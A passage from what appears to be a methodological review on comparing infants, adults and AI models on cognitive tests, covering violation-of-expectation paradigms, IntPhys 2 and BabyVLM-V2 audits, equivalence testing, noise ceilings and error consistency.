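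Violation of expectation, the method behind the IntPhys films, shows viewers an event that should not happen. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used it with five-month-olds. The infants watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the impossible event, it completed the swing, passing through the space the box should have filled. Infants looked longer at the impossible event even though the full swing was the movement they already knew, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation.

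The infants might still have preferred the full swing because it contains more movement. To test this, researchers can show other infants the same movements with the box out of the way. If the preference disappears, the first group probably expected the box to stop the screen. The result doesn't show how infants represent the hidden box. Because it is an average over a group, it also doesn't show whether any particular infant had the expectation.

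All three procedures compare infants' looking between conditions, whereas an adult can judge a single item. So infant data are better matched with a machine's choice between two films, and adult data with its judgment of a single film.

### Substitutes for instructions in machines

Machines need their own versions of the things an experimenter arranges for people:

| | Adults | Infants | Machines |
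|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An explanation | Repeated trials that set up an expectation | A prompt, or a scoring rule applied to the output |
| Practice | Example items | Familiarisation trials | Examples in the prompt, or extra training on the task |
| Memory | Lasts the whole session | Lasts for at least part of the session | Limited to the text or frames in the input |
| Attention | Requests to watch closely, short sessions | Attractive pictures, trials that end when the infant looks away | The choice of frames or words to feed in |

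The entries in a row can differ greatly in strength. Ten example films acquaint an adult with the material, but ten thousand training examples can teach a machine the ability being tested. An adult who judges the fiftieth film has seen 49 others, while a model that receives each film separately retains nothing from the earlier ones. A video model does not get bored, but if it receives one frame per second, it can miss an event that lasts half a second. The resulting error looks like inattention, though the information never reached the model.

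### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and the effort of responding. Dupoux mentions that eight-month-olds already show knowledge of which sound sequences their language allows, but children between one and three are slow to master those sequences in their own speech. A researcher who tested only speech would conclude that children acquire this knowledge later than they do.

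Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He argued that a difference in behaviour may come from superficial limits on one side, and called for "species-fair" comparisons that equalise those limits. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. For example, people could view the same 16 frames of a film that a video model receives.

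The distinction can also become an excuse, because a defender can blame any failure on the test. To avoid this, the defender has to name the obstacle and predict what happens when researchers remove it.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested such a prediction. A task demand, in their sense, is a difficulty unrelated to the ability under study. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder as arithmetic, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand on reading. Developmental psychologists think that such demands hide the abilities of young children in particular, so Hu and Frank predicted that they would hurt small language models more than large ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of four tasks:

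| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
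| Recognising the grammatical sentence in a pair | Answer a question about which is more grammatical | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

The models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This link with model size was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. In both tasks, the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding version.

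Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the first two tasks. Suppose one model can answer 10% of the questions and another 80%, and both guess on the rest when given two options. The weak model would score 10% when writing answers and 55% when choosing them, while the strong one would score 80% and 90%. Hu and Frank measured gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On that scale the weak model's gap is 2.4 and the strong one's is 0.8, even though the written test doesn't understate either model's ability. On the tempting questions, small models slightly favored the right answer over the tempting one, but they favored unrelated answers over both, which is poor evidence of a hidden ability to reason.

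The other two tasks don't have this problem, because word prediction has no options to guess between and both grammar tests offer two. The word-prediction result is the strongest, because the grammar gap was nearly flat in two of the five model families, whose models were close to chance when they had to answer a question. Hu and Frank used one prompt per task and no instruction-tuned models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. Pasternak's later experiments on emphasis gave consistent results for small models, but having to answer a question no longer hindered some larger ones.

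This matters for the benchmarks Dupoux had in mind because models trained on only as much language as a child receives are usually small. If an infant only has to look while a small model has to interpret a written question, the comparison favours the infant.

### An audit of IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested people and machines on the same films, but under rather different conditions. The benchmark extends the four-film design of IntPhys to realistic scenes and moving cameras. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear. The sets cover permanence, constancy of shape, continuity and solidity, and in every film something is hidden for a while. The main part has 1,012 films, and a held-out part with secret answers has 344.

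Human participants first watched ten films of possible events and learned that these showed plausible behaviour. They then rated up to 96 films each, from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each film, and the majority judgement was used.

Language models that accept video received one film at a time with a written prompt. To make up for the missing practice, Bordes and colleagues explained in some prompts that the film came from a simulator and that the model should ignore the quality of the simulation. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a digit in one version. The researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. For models that predict video, they used prediction error as a measure of surprise.

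| Test-taker | Main films | Held-out films |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 (video predictor) | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| Cosmos (video predictor) | 49.4% | 48.8% |

Guessing gives 50%. The differences in procedure push these figures in both directions:

| Difference | Whom it helps |
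|---|---|
| Only people saw ten practice films | People |
| People could learn from one film to the next | People |
| Three people shared each verdict | People |
| People saw whole films, most models a selection of frames | People |
| Language models had to answer yes or no | Probably people |
| Models received credit for their best run | Models |
| Video predictors compared two films, people judged one | Models |

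If the three raters erred independently, a majority-vote score of 96.4% corresponds to about 89% for one person. The gap to Gemini 2.5 Flash then shrinks from 41 percentage points to 33.

The best-run rule, by contrast, inflates the models' scores. If a program guesses on 1,012 films, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the best of 12 independent guessing runs would average about 52.6%. Qwen-VL 2.5's 52.3% is slightly lower than that, so it is no evidence of ability. The held-out films avoid this problem because each model took them only once, with its best settings from the main part. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 56.1% on them, so its small advantage over guessing probably wasn't just luck.

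The response format matters less than it seems to, because a four-point scale has no midpoint, so every rating still amounts to a yes or a no. The practice films may have helped people more, by showing them what a normal film looks like. A model that gives possible films a plausibility of 0.9 and impossible ones 0.7 separates them perfectly, but if any score above 0.5 counts as a "yes", it gets half of them wrong.

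The wording could also cause failures that have nothing to do with physics. Qwen-VL 2.5 could not follow the instruction to answer with 0 or 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it answered yes or no than when it answered with a digit. The main table lists each model's best result, which largely removes this problem.

V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% means it got 291 of 506 pairs right. When Bordes and colleagues had the predictors judge films one at a time, as people did, accuracy fell closer to chance. The matching rule from infant research could justify either method, since pairs suit a comparison with infants but the human data came from adults judging single films.

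Measuring the effects of practice, memory and missing frames would require further experiments. Giving the language models more frames lowered most of their scores, so the selection of frames was not the only problem. Memory could well be another. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys but 53.8% on the main films of IntPhys 2, where objects stay hidden for longer. It may have learned something about objects and then lost track of them. Showing it the same scenes with shorter and longer periods of hiding would test whether memory was the cause. In the human tests, researchers could drop the practice films, score people individually and show them only the frames that a model receives.

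Even with these corrections, people would probably have stayed well ahead of the 2025 models. The participants also did far better than people tested on the hidden changes in the original IntPhys. Pooling explains only part of that improvement, so the new films may be clearer or the raters more careful.

### Newer results on the same films

More lifelike training data did not close the gap. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other video models, one of them also trained on SAYCam, scored 52% to 54%. The recordings cover a small part of what a child sees and don't capture what a child feels when pushing or dropping things, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could learn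 intuitive physics from experience like a child's.

Trained classifiers do somewhat better. Esmati and colleagues applied theirs to seven video models and obtained roughly 55% to 68% on single films, depending on the model and the physical principle. Unlike the human participants, the classifiers had trained on labelled impossible films.

The test conditions for language models have changed too. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes an evaluation on all 1,012 main films that shows models 16 evenly spaced frames from each film. One version asks for a yes or no in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and another allows 512 tokens for a structured answer that ends in a verdict. Answers that the scoring program cannot interpret count as wrong, so the score again depends on formatting as well as physics. The evaluation also records the difference between accuracy on possible and impossible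 films, so a model that says "yes" to everything has a gap of 100 points, unlike one that guesses at random. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low, but newer models have replaced them, so their scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

One result appears to come close to human accuracy. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four image encoders, which are networks that turn each frame of a film into a list of numbers. These numbers trace a path as the film plays. In each pair of films, the method labels the one with the more irregular path as impossible. On IntPhys 2, the single encoders got 58.8% to 61.7% of the pairs right, a majority vote got 77.5%, and a combination called "OR" got 93.3%.

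Internò and colleagues describe OR as following whichever encoder is most confident. To reach 93.3% that way, encoders that are each right about 60% of the time would have to be most confident almost exactly when they are right. The figures better fit a rule that counts a pair as correct if any of the four encoders gets it right. Under that rule, four independent random guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, would score 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 93.75%.

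OR also got all 18 pairs of films from neuroscience experiments right, while no encoder got more than 11. In a breakdown of IntPhys 2 by difficulty, the majority vote scored about 69%, which is what four voters guessing at random would be expected to score if a two-two tie counted as correct (11/16 = 68.75%). In the same breakdown, OR scored between 85% and 92% on easy, medium and hard films, so its average over all of them cannot be 93.3%.

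If an answer counted as correct whenever any one encoder got it right, the 93.3% depends on the answer key, because only someone who knows the answer can tell which encoder to follow, and no program could achieve it on new films. The single encoders' scores of around 60% are safer figures, but they come from comparing pairs, which is easier than the task people had.

### Turning a toddler test into a machine benchmark

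IntPhys 2 began as a benchmark for machines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, started from a test for children, the NIH Baby Toolbox, which clinicians and researchers use to assess development from 1 to 42 months. They turned its vision-related measures into ten tasks for models that process images and text, and named the collection the DevCV Toolbox. The original has only a few items per measure, and its cartoon drawings look nothing like the SAYCam videos on which they trained their own "baby model". They therefore built thousands of new items, most of them from those videos. The response often had to change as well:

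| What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Hears a word and looks at one of two drawings while an eye tracker records | Reads the word and answers A or B for two photographs |
| Hears a word and touches one of four drawings | Reads the word and answers A, B, C or D for four photographs |
| Points at a named drawing | Names the quarter of a video frame that contains the object |
| Taps the wall behind which a creature has hidden | Names the side on which an object left the picture |
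| Remembers cartoon animals for six to eight minutes | Remembers five objects with no delay |
| Sees up to four dots for one second and says how many | Receives a picture of up to four objects between two blank ones |

Some of these changes affect what the task measures. The one-second limit stops children from counting the dots, so they have to recognise the number at a glance. Blank pictures before and after the dots do not limit how much processing a model can do, so the machine version may test ordinary counting. Without a delay, the memory task tests whether a model can find something in its current input. The looking task does not require infants to answer a question, but the model must understand one and reply with a letter.

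To help with the last problem, Wang and colleagues trained their model further on about 113,000 examples in the tasks' format. The model then averaged 63.9%, compared with 31.8% for guessing, 87.6% for GPT-5 and 93.0% for adults. Extra training like this can remove an unfair demand, but it can also teach the model the test itself.

The results suggest that it did some of both. The baby model chose the picture with more objects 99.7% of the time when the items came from its training domain and used matching layouts. On the original toolbox version of that task, it got 13 of 24 right, which is about chance. When counting up to 12 objects, it was correct for 47% of pictures (chance is 8%), but it scored near chance on the task with up to four objects and blank pictures, which it had not been trained on. The objects and the counting were much the same, so the unfamiliar format probably caused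 the low scores.

Familiar scenes also helped the model. Its average fell to 48.8% on versions of the tasks built from videos that adults had recorded. Adult participants scored about the same as before (93.5%), so the new items are unlikely to have been simply harder.

The human figures come from 11 adults, who took eight of the ten tasks. Their high scores show that most items have clear answers, which is a useful check on the photographs. Adult scores cannot show whether a two-year-old would find the items easy, or whether the same items would be hard for children and models. Wang and colleagues have prepared three of the tasks for children to take online, but had not begun that study when they published and expected the full survey to take a couple of years.

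Almost none of the original norms can be applied to machines. A norm is a set of results from a reference sample of children that a tester uses to compare a child with others of the same age. In the original vocabulary test, a program picks each item based on the child's earlier answers, and a statistical model converts the pattern of answers into an ability score adjusted for age. The machine version gives every item and reports the percentage correct. The original score can't be calculated for this version because it is unknown how difficult children find its photographs.

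The new version keeps the original test's intended content. Wang and colleagues used only words from a standard inventory of early vocabulary and chose wrong answers that resemble the right one in sound or meaning, loosely following the original's proportions. They also kept the recommended ages, such as 25 months and over for the vocabulary task, but those ages apply to the original test, with its drawings and touchscreen. A model's score of 63.9% therefore does not correspond to any age in months until children have taken the new version.

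## Deciding whether people and machines perform alike

Dupoux asked for "numerically overlapping results" when people and machines take the same test, but did not say whether the averages of two groups should overlap or one machine's score should fall within the spread of individual people's scores. The two comparisons can give different answers for the same data, and a noisy test makes both easier to pass.

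### Averages, individuals and margins

Checking whether the confidence intervals around two averages overlap is common, but overlap does not show that the averages are equal, or even that the data are compatible with equal averages. Suppose 25 people average 80% on a test and 25 trained instances of a model average 74%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence intervals, about 76% to 84% and 70% to 78%, overlap, yet an ordinary significance test finds a difference (p ≈ 0.04).

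Intervals are also more likely to overlap when there are few test-takers, so a researcher who hopes for a match has a reason to keep the sample small. With five people and five instances, averages of 80% and 60% would have overlapping intervals, whereas with 10,000 of each, even averages of 80% and 79% would not.

A machine's rank among individual people does not depend on sample size in this way. An instance that scores 74% is 0.6 standard deviations below the human average, and about 27% of people do worse. Testing more people makes this percentage more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. The comparison is suited to judging whether a machine could be one of the people, but not whether it resembles a typical person.

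Comparing people and machines is harder with several tests. An ordinary person has a 64% chance of scoring outside the middle 95% of people on at least one of 20 unrelated tests (1 − 0.95²⁰), so it is unreasonable to require a machine to score within that range on all of them. A machine can also score within the range on every test and still perform unlike any person. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.90 in people, and a machine scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Each score is unremarkable, but the gap between them is 3, more than six times the standard deviation of that gap in people (0.45).

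To show that two averages are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. The averages count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, invented results might be:

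| Machine minus people | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | −4.5 to 0.5 | no difference found | equivalent |
| −2 | 3.0 | −6.9 to 2.9 | no difference found | undecided |
| −3 | 1.0 | −4.6 to −1.4 | different | equivalent |
| −10 | 2.0 | −13.3 to −6.7 | different | not equivalent |

The second row matters most. If researchers treat "no difference found" as a match, noise in a study makes it easier to claim that people and machines are alike. In an equivalence test, the same noise makes the result inconclusive.

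The researcher has to choose the margin within which scores count as alike before seeing the results, and base it on the purpose of the comparison, because statistics cannot supply it. If nine-month-olds average 60% and twelve-month-olds 66%, a margin of 6 points would count a model that scores like the older children as performing like the younger ones, so 3 points would be more sensible. Stating the margin in percentage points is also safer than using standard deviations, because noise increases the standard deviation and would therefore widen the margin.

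### Noise makes everyone look alike

Suppose people average 80% on a 20-item test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a machine's expected score is 70%, one standard deviation below the average. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people do worse than the machine, so it looks like an ordinary, slightly weak test-taker.

Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.20. Of the total variance of 100, only 20 then comes from real differences between people, and 80 is error. If the researchers extend the test to 400 items of the same kind, the error variance falls to a twentieth, and the standard deviation becomes √(20 + 4), or about 4.9 points. The people and the machine have not changed, but the machine is now two standard deviations below the average:

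| | 20 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation of people's scores | 10 points | 4.9 points |
| Machine's distance below the average | 1.0 standard deviation | 2.0 standard deviations |
| People who score below 70% | 16% | 2% |
| Middle 95% of people | 60% to 100% | 70.4% to 89.6% |

On the short test, any machine with an expected score between about 60% and 100% falls within the normal human range. The machine's score also varies by chance. A machine with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly will reach the human average of 80% on about one 20-item test in four, but almost never on a 400-item test.

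A report that a machine is indistinguishable from people means little unless it also gives the test's reliability. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* quotes several published articles that state or imply that poor reliability is harmless when researchers compare groups. It attributes this mistake to confusing differences between groups with effects within one group, which can be robust even when the test is unreliable.

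Adding items or participants does not remove every kind of noise. Suppose people who would get 90% right with full attention guess on half the items of a two-option test because they are distracted. They score 70%, the same as a machine that is never distracted and whose true accuracy is 70%. A longer test or an equivalence test would only confirm the match. Researchers can guard against this by showing that the same test, given in the same way, separates groups known to differ, such as two age groups or a weak and a strong model. If the test can't separate those groups, its failure to separate people from machines is uninformative.

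### Noise ceilings

Two test-takers with the same total score may also find different items hard. Researchers can check for this by correlating, across items, the share of people who get each item right with the machine's score on it. Noise in the human averages keeps even a perfect model's correlation below 1, and this upper limit is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose 40 people answer 100 items. If the split-half correlation between two random groups of 20 is 0.47, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for the averages of all 40. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of this:

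noise ceiling = √0.64 = 0.80.

If a model's scores correlate with the human averages at 0.60, dividing by the ceiling corrects for the noise. The general formula, which reverses the one for how noise weakens a correlation, also allows for noise on the machine's side:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of human data × reliability of machine data).

For one deterministic model, the machine's reliability is 1, so the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For a claim about the learning procedure, researchers can instead use the correlation between instances trained with different seeds as the machine's reliability. If that is 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.83, which estimates how well the average of many instances would match people.

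Van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, point out that split-half reliability looks like a correlation but is the largest share of variance a model can explain. The highest possible correlation is therefore its square root. If reliability is 0.64, that ceiling is 0.80, and a model with a correlation of 0.60 reaches 75% of it. Researchers can easily forget the square root, divide by 0.64 and report 94%. In the paper's analysis of the literature, this overly generous reading was the most common one.

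*Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares neural networks with people on cognitive tasks, states the general correction formula but reports the uncorrected correlation, with the human split-half correlation beside it as a ceiling. Readers can therefore see how much of a result comes from the data and how much from the correction. But a model without noise could exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling is the split-half correlation itself rather than its square root.

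When answers are categories, researchers can use people's disagreement with each other to estimate the highest score a model could reach. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* does this for the emotions people see in the same faces. As a simple example, suppose ten people label three faces, splitting 10 to 0 on the first, 7 to 3 on the second and 5 to 5 on the third. A model that gives one label per face can match at most 22 of the 30 answers, or 73%.

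### When a corrected correlation misleads

The correction is least trustworthy when it is largest. Suppose researchers train a separate model on recordings from each infant's home, correlate the models' scores with the infants' scores, and find a correlation of 0.10. If the test-retest reliability is 0.065, as Cristia and colleagues found for infant speech tests, the corrected correlation is 0.39. If the reliability is 0.25, the upper end of their confidence interval, the corrected correlation is 0.20. The lower end is negative, so the formula gives no answer there. Corrected values can also exceed 1. Even in the easier example above, with 100 items, the observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.71. Correcting that interval gives 0.57 to 0.89, before allowing for uncertainty in the reliability.

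The ceiling can also be wrong because people differ from one another. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the common estimators and checked them on simulated data. Their work concerns brain recordings, but the same problem arises with a table of people and test items. If speakers of two dialects take a grammar test, two random halves of the group will contain different mixtures of dialects. The halves then agree less than measurement noise alone would predict, so the estimated ceiling is too low. This error shrinks as the number of people grows for models of the group average, but for models of individuals, comparing each person with the average of the others gives a ceiling that stays too low however many people take part.

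Shared noise, by contrast, raises the estimated ceiling. For example, if everyone sees the items in the same order and tires towards the end, the late items look consistently hard. When only a lower limit for the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected one, capped at 1. In the example this would be 0.60 to 0.75, which is less impressive than a single corrected figure but more honest about the uncertainty.

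A high corrected correlation also does not explain why the model matches people. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained vision networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. Several networks reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. One family, VGG, did so mainly by tracking the images' technical quality, which correlates with perceived authenticity. Correcting for noise in the human ratings does not show whether a model has learned the construct or something correlated with it.

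The formula is easier to justify when researchers use it to rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' accuracy on each question. On one benchmark, each model's pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75, yet the patterns of different models hardly correlated. With reliabilities that high, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.38 or more, so noise alone cannot explain correlations near zero.

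Reaching the noise ceiling does not prove a model correct. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* states that researchers cannot statistically reject a model of brain activity if its performance is not significantly below the ceiling. They would need more data to find its remaining faults.

### Failing on the same items

Error consistency compares patterns without averaging over people first. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether two test-takers fail on the same items more often than chance predicts. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of items:

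c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ) applied to whether answers are right or wrong. Its chance agreement, c_exp, is the share of items that both test-takers would get right or both get wrong by chance. Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 items right. By chance, they would both get about 64 items right and both miss about 4, so c_exp is 0.68. If they actually both miss 12, they both get 72 right, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

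Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to altered photographs, such as line drawings, silhouettes and objects with the surface texture of something else. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Some of the results, for the images with conflicting shape and texture, were:

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard vision network | 0.068 |
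| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.066 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks made the same mistakes as each other, but these mistakes bore little resemblance to people's. CORnet-S was then the leading model on Brain-Score, which measures how similar models are to the brain, but its errors resembled those of an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

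They treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two sorting algorithms can work quite differently and always produce the same list. But a shared strategy doesn't always produce consistent errors, because lapses of attention cause errors on random items. Two people with identical strategies who fail only through lapses would have a κ near zero. A low κ between people and machines is therefore informative only if people agree well with each other, as they did here.

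Error consistency is a noisier measure than early reports suggested. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the items. Even with 400 trials, an interval can be 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known comparison of 52 vision models. When they reanalysed that comparison, they still found that people are more consistent with each other than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been second.

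Accuracy also limits κ. If a person gets 80% right and a machine 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if the person also fails on every item that the machine gets wrong. If the machine is perfect, κ is zero. So a machine can look less human just because it is more accurate, and a low κ is hard to interpret unless accuracies are similar. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per test-taker and an accuracy of about 75%. That is feasible for adults and machines but not for infants, who may complete only 14 trials. For infants, researchers can at best compare item difficulties averaged over many children.

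Later results are mixed. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people agreed with each other more than with almost any model on distorted images. However, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that on a test of how viewers group visual elements, the strongest models scored 0.54 to 0.59 against a panel of ten people. Individual people scored between 0.31 and 0.62 against the rest of the panel, with an average of 0.49, so the best models were within the human range. The wide gap found in 2020 was specific to the networks and images tested.

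### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* compared 97 people with 150 runs of three AI agents, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked at more than whether their answers were right. It reported "statistical parity" on 13 of the 30 tasks, meaning only that a statistical test found no significant difference in scores (p ≥ 0.05).

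The median gap on those 13 tasks was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, but the result is closer to undecided than to evidence that people and machines perform equally well. With these sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for a gap that size is roughly −0.18 to 0.34, even if we count every run as independent. The ten-trial limit probably also made the scores unreliable, and with a reliability of 0.25, an observed gap of 0.34 could reflect a true gap of 0.68.

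The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents using features of how they behaved. In a card game, for example, the features included how often a player repeated a choice after winning. The table gives the average AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Tasks | Classifier given only the score | Classifier given behavioural features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matched scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
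| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The behaviour clearly contained information that the scores did not. Some of that information may have little to do with cognition, though. Agents received screenshots and returned an action such as a pair of coordinates, which a program turned into a click, so features such as the smoothness of a cursor's path may reflect this interface. The classifiers were also trained and tested on runs of the same three models, so they may have learned to recognise those models more than machines in general. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, whose name suggests a commercial interest in telling people and machines apart.

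The second half of the study asked whether machines can learn to behave like people. The researchers trained language models of five sizes on human choices in one of three tasks. In a second version, they also trained the models to match the human averages of chosen features. They then counted how often a classifier that had never seen these models judged a run more likely human than not:

| Training | Chosen features | Other features of the same task | A different task |
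|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices only | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Human choices and chosen features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| The same, largest model | 90.5% | 59% | 18% |

For comparison, the original agents passed in fewer than 8% of runs. The largest model therefore almost always passed as human on the features it was trained on, but rarely on a new task.

Dupoux defined indistinguishability relative to a given set of tests, so these results don't refute it, even though agents with human-like scores plainly did not behave like people. A behavioural feature is a measurement like any other, and adding the features to the set changes the verdict without contradicting the earlier one. The results do show that "indistinguishable on these tests" does not imply "indistinguishable", because the fine-tuned models passed on one set and failed on the next.

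Deciding which measurements belong in the set is harder. A researcher studying what a child has learned about language can reasonably ignore the order of mouse clicks, but not the child's mistakes, which are often the best evidence of what the child has learned. In a card-sorting task, continuing to use an old rule after it has changed bears directly on how the test-taker learns rules. But if researchers can drop any measurement that a machine fails, they can make every machine indistinguishable from people. They therefore need to fix the set before the machine takes the tests and give a reason for each exclusion. The drop from 90.5% to 18% is also a good reason to keep some tests out of the training data.

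### The highest score and the best match

Leaderboards rank machines by how many items they get right. For a model of a child, this can favour the wrong machine. Suppose nine-month-olds do better with frequent words than with rare ones, and researchers compare them with three invented models:

| | Frequent words | Rare words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month-olds | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
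| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model C | 75% | 47% | 61% |

Model C is the best match for the infants because it has difficulty with the same words, even though model A has the highest score and model B has exactly the infants' average. Model A ranks first only when researchers score models against a linguistic description of what a listener should get from the speech. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) distinguishes this approach from comparison with real infants' data.

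More accurate models do not always make more human-like errors. In the 2020 experiments on vision, networks that were better at classifying ordinary photographs made errors that were more human-like on silhouettes, no more human-like on line drawings, and less human-like on the ordinary photographs themselves.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, have become steadily better at matching human behaviour. The later training that turns them into assistants makes the match worse, and this loss has grown from an average of 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect is still small, but researchers who use the newest assistant may not get the closest available match to people.

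A model that learns over time may match a young child best at an early stage of training. Researchers can save copies of the model as it learns and look for the one whose results resemble those of nine-month-olds. If the infants score 60% on a test and researchers choose the copy that also scores 60%, the match is not evidence that the model performs like infants, because they selected the copy for that score. The evidence has to come from other tests that the same copy takes without further adjustment.

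## Choosing tests by all three criteria

A benchmark needs several tests, and a test that suits adults may be impossible for infants or meaningless for machines. Dupoux drew up a table of six candidate tasks for language, each with a version for adults, children and machines:

| Question for adults | Version for children | Version for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Does this utterance sound good? | Preferential looking (9 months), acceptability judgment (2 years) | Probability or reconstruction error |
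| Are these the same sound, word or meaning? | Habituation (from birth) | ABX, or similarity between representations |
| Is this word part of this sentence? | Word spotting (8 months) | Searching recordings for a spoken word |
| Does this word refer to this thing? | Matching words with pictures (11 to 16 months) | Captioning pictures, resolving ambiguous pronouns |
| Is this sentence true here? | Truth judgment (3 years) | Answering questions about pictures |
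| Would people say this to mean that? | Choosing one of three rewards (5 years) | "?" |

The question mark is Dupoux's own. He thought that most of these tests worked well in adults and that the difficulty lay with children, but he did not grade them. Later evidence suggests these grades for three of the rows:

| Task | Validity | Reliability | Administrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an utterance is well formed | Good, if the items are minimal pairs and shortcut baselines fail | Good for adult averages, doubtful for individual infants | Good for adults and machines, poor for toddlers |
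| Judging whether two sounds are the same | Fair, because infants may react to a change of voice or loudness | Good for adults and machines, close to zero for individual infants | Good from birth, and machines need no extra training |
| Matching a word to its referent | Good, but it depends on the wrong pictures | Probably good once a child can point to dozens of pictures, uncertain before that | Good from infancy to adulthood, if the machine accepts both words and pictures |

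Tests of well-formedness judgment are weakest for toddlers. Dupoux lists acceptability judgments by two-year-olds, but Vázquez Martínez and Yang argue that young children cannot make them reliably. Looking tests cover infants, which leaves a gap of several years before children can make these judgments.

Word-picture matching has the widest age range, but the machine versions in Dupoux's table are poor equivalents of the human test. A captioning program has to produce words, while a child only has to choose a picture. Many newer models can take almost the same test as the child because they can calculate how well a word fits each picture.

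### The order of the checks

Averaging the three grades would be a mistake, because a test that fails on validity is useless however reliable it is. The order of the checks matters too. Noise alone keeps a perfectly valid test with a reliability of 0.20 from correlating above 0.45 with school grades. A researcher who starts with that correlation may discard a good test that only needs more items. A sensible order is:

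1. Define the construct and match the items. Run a shortcut baseline and an untrained network, which should both score at chance.
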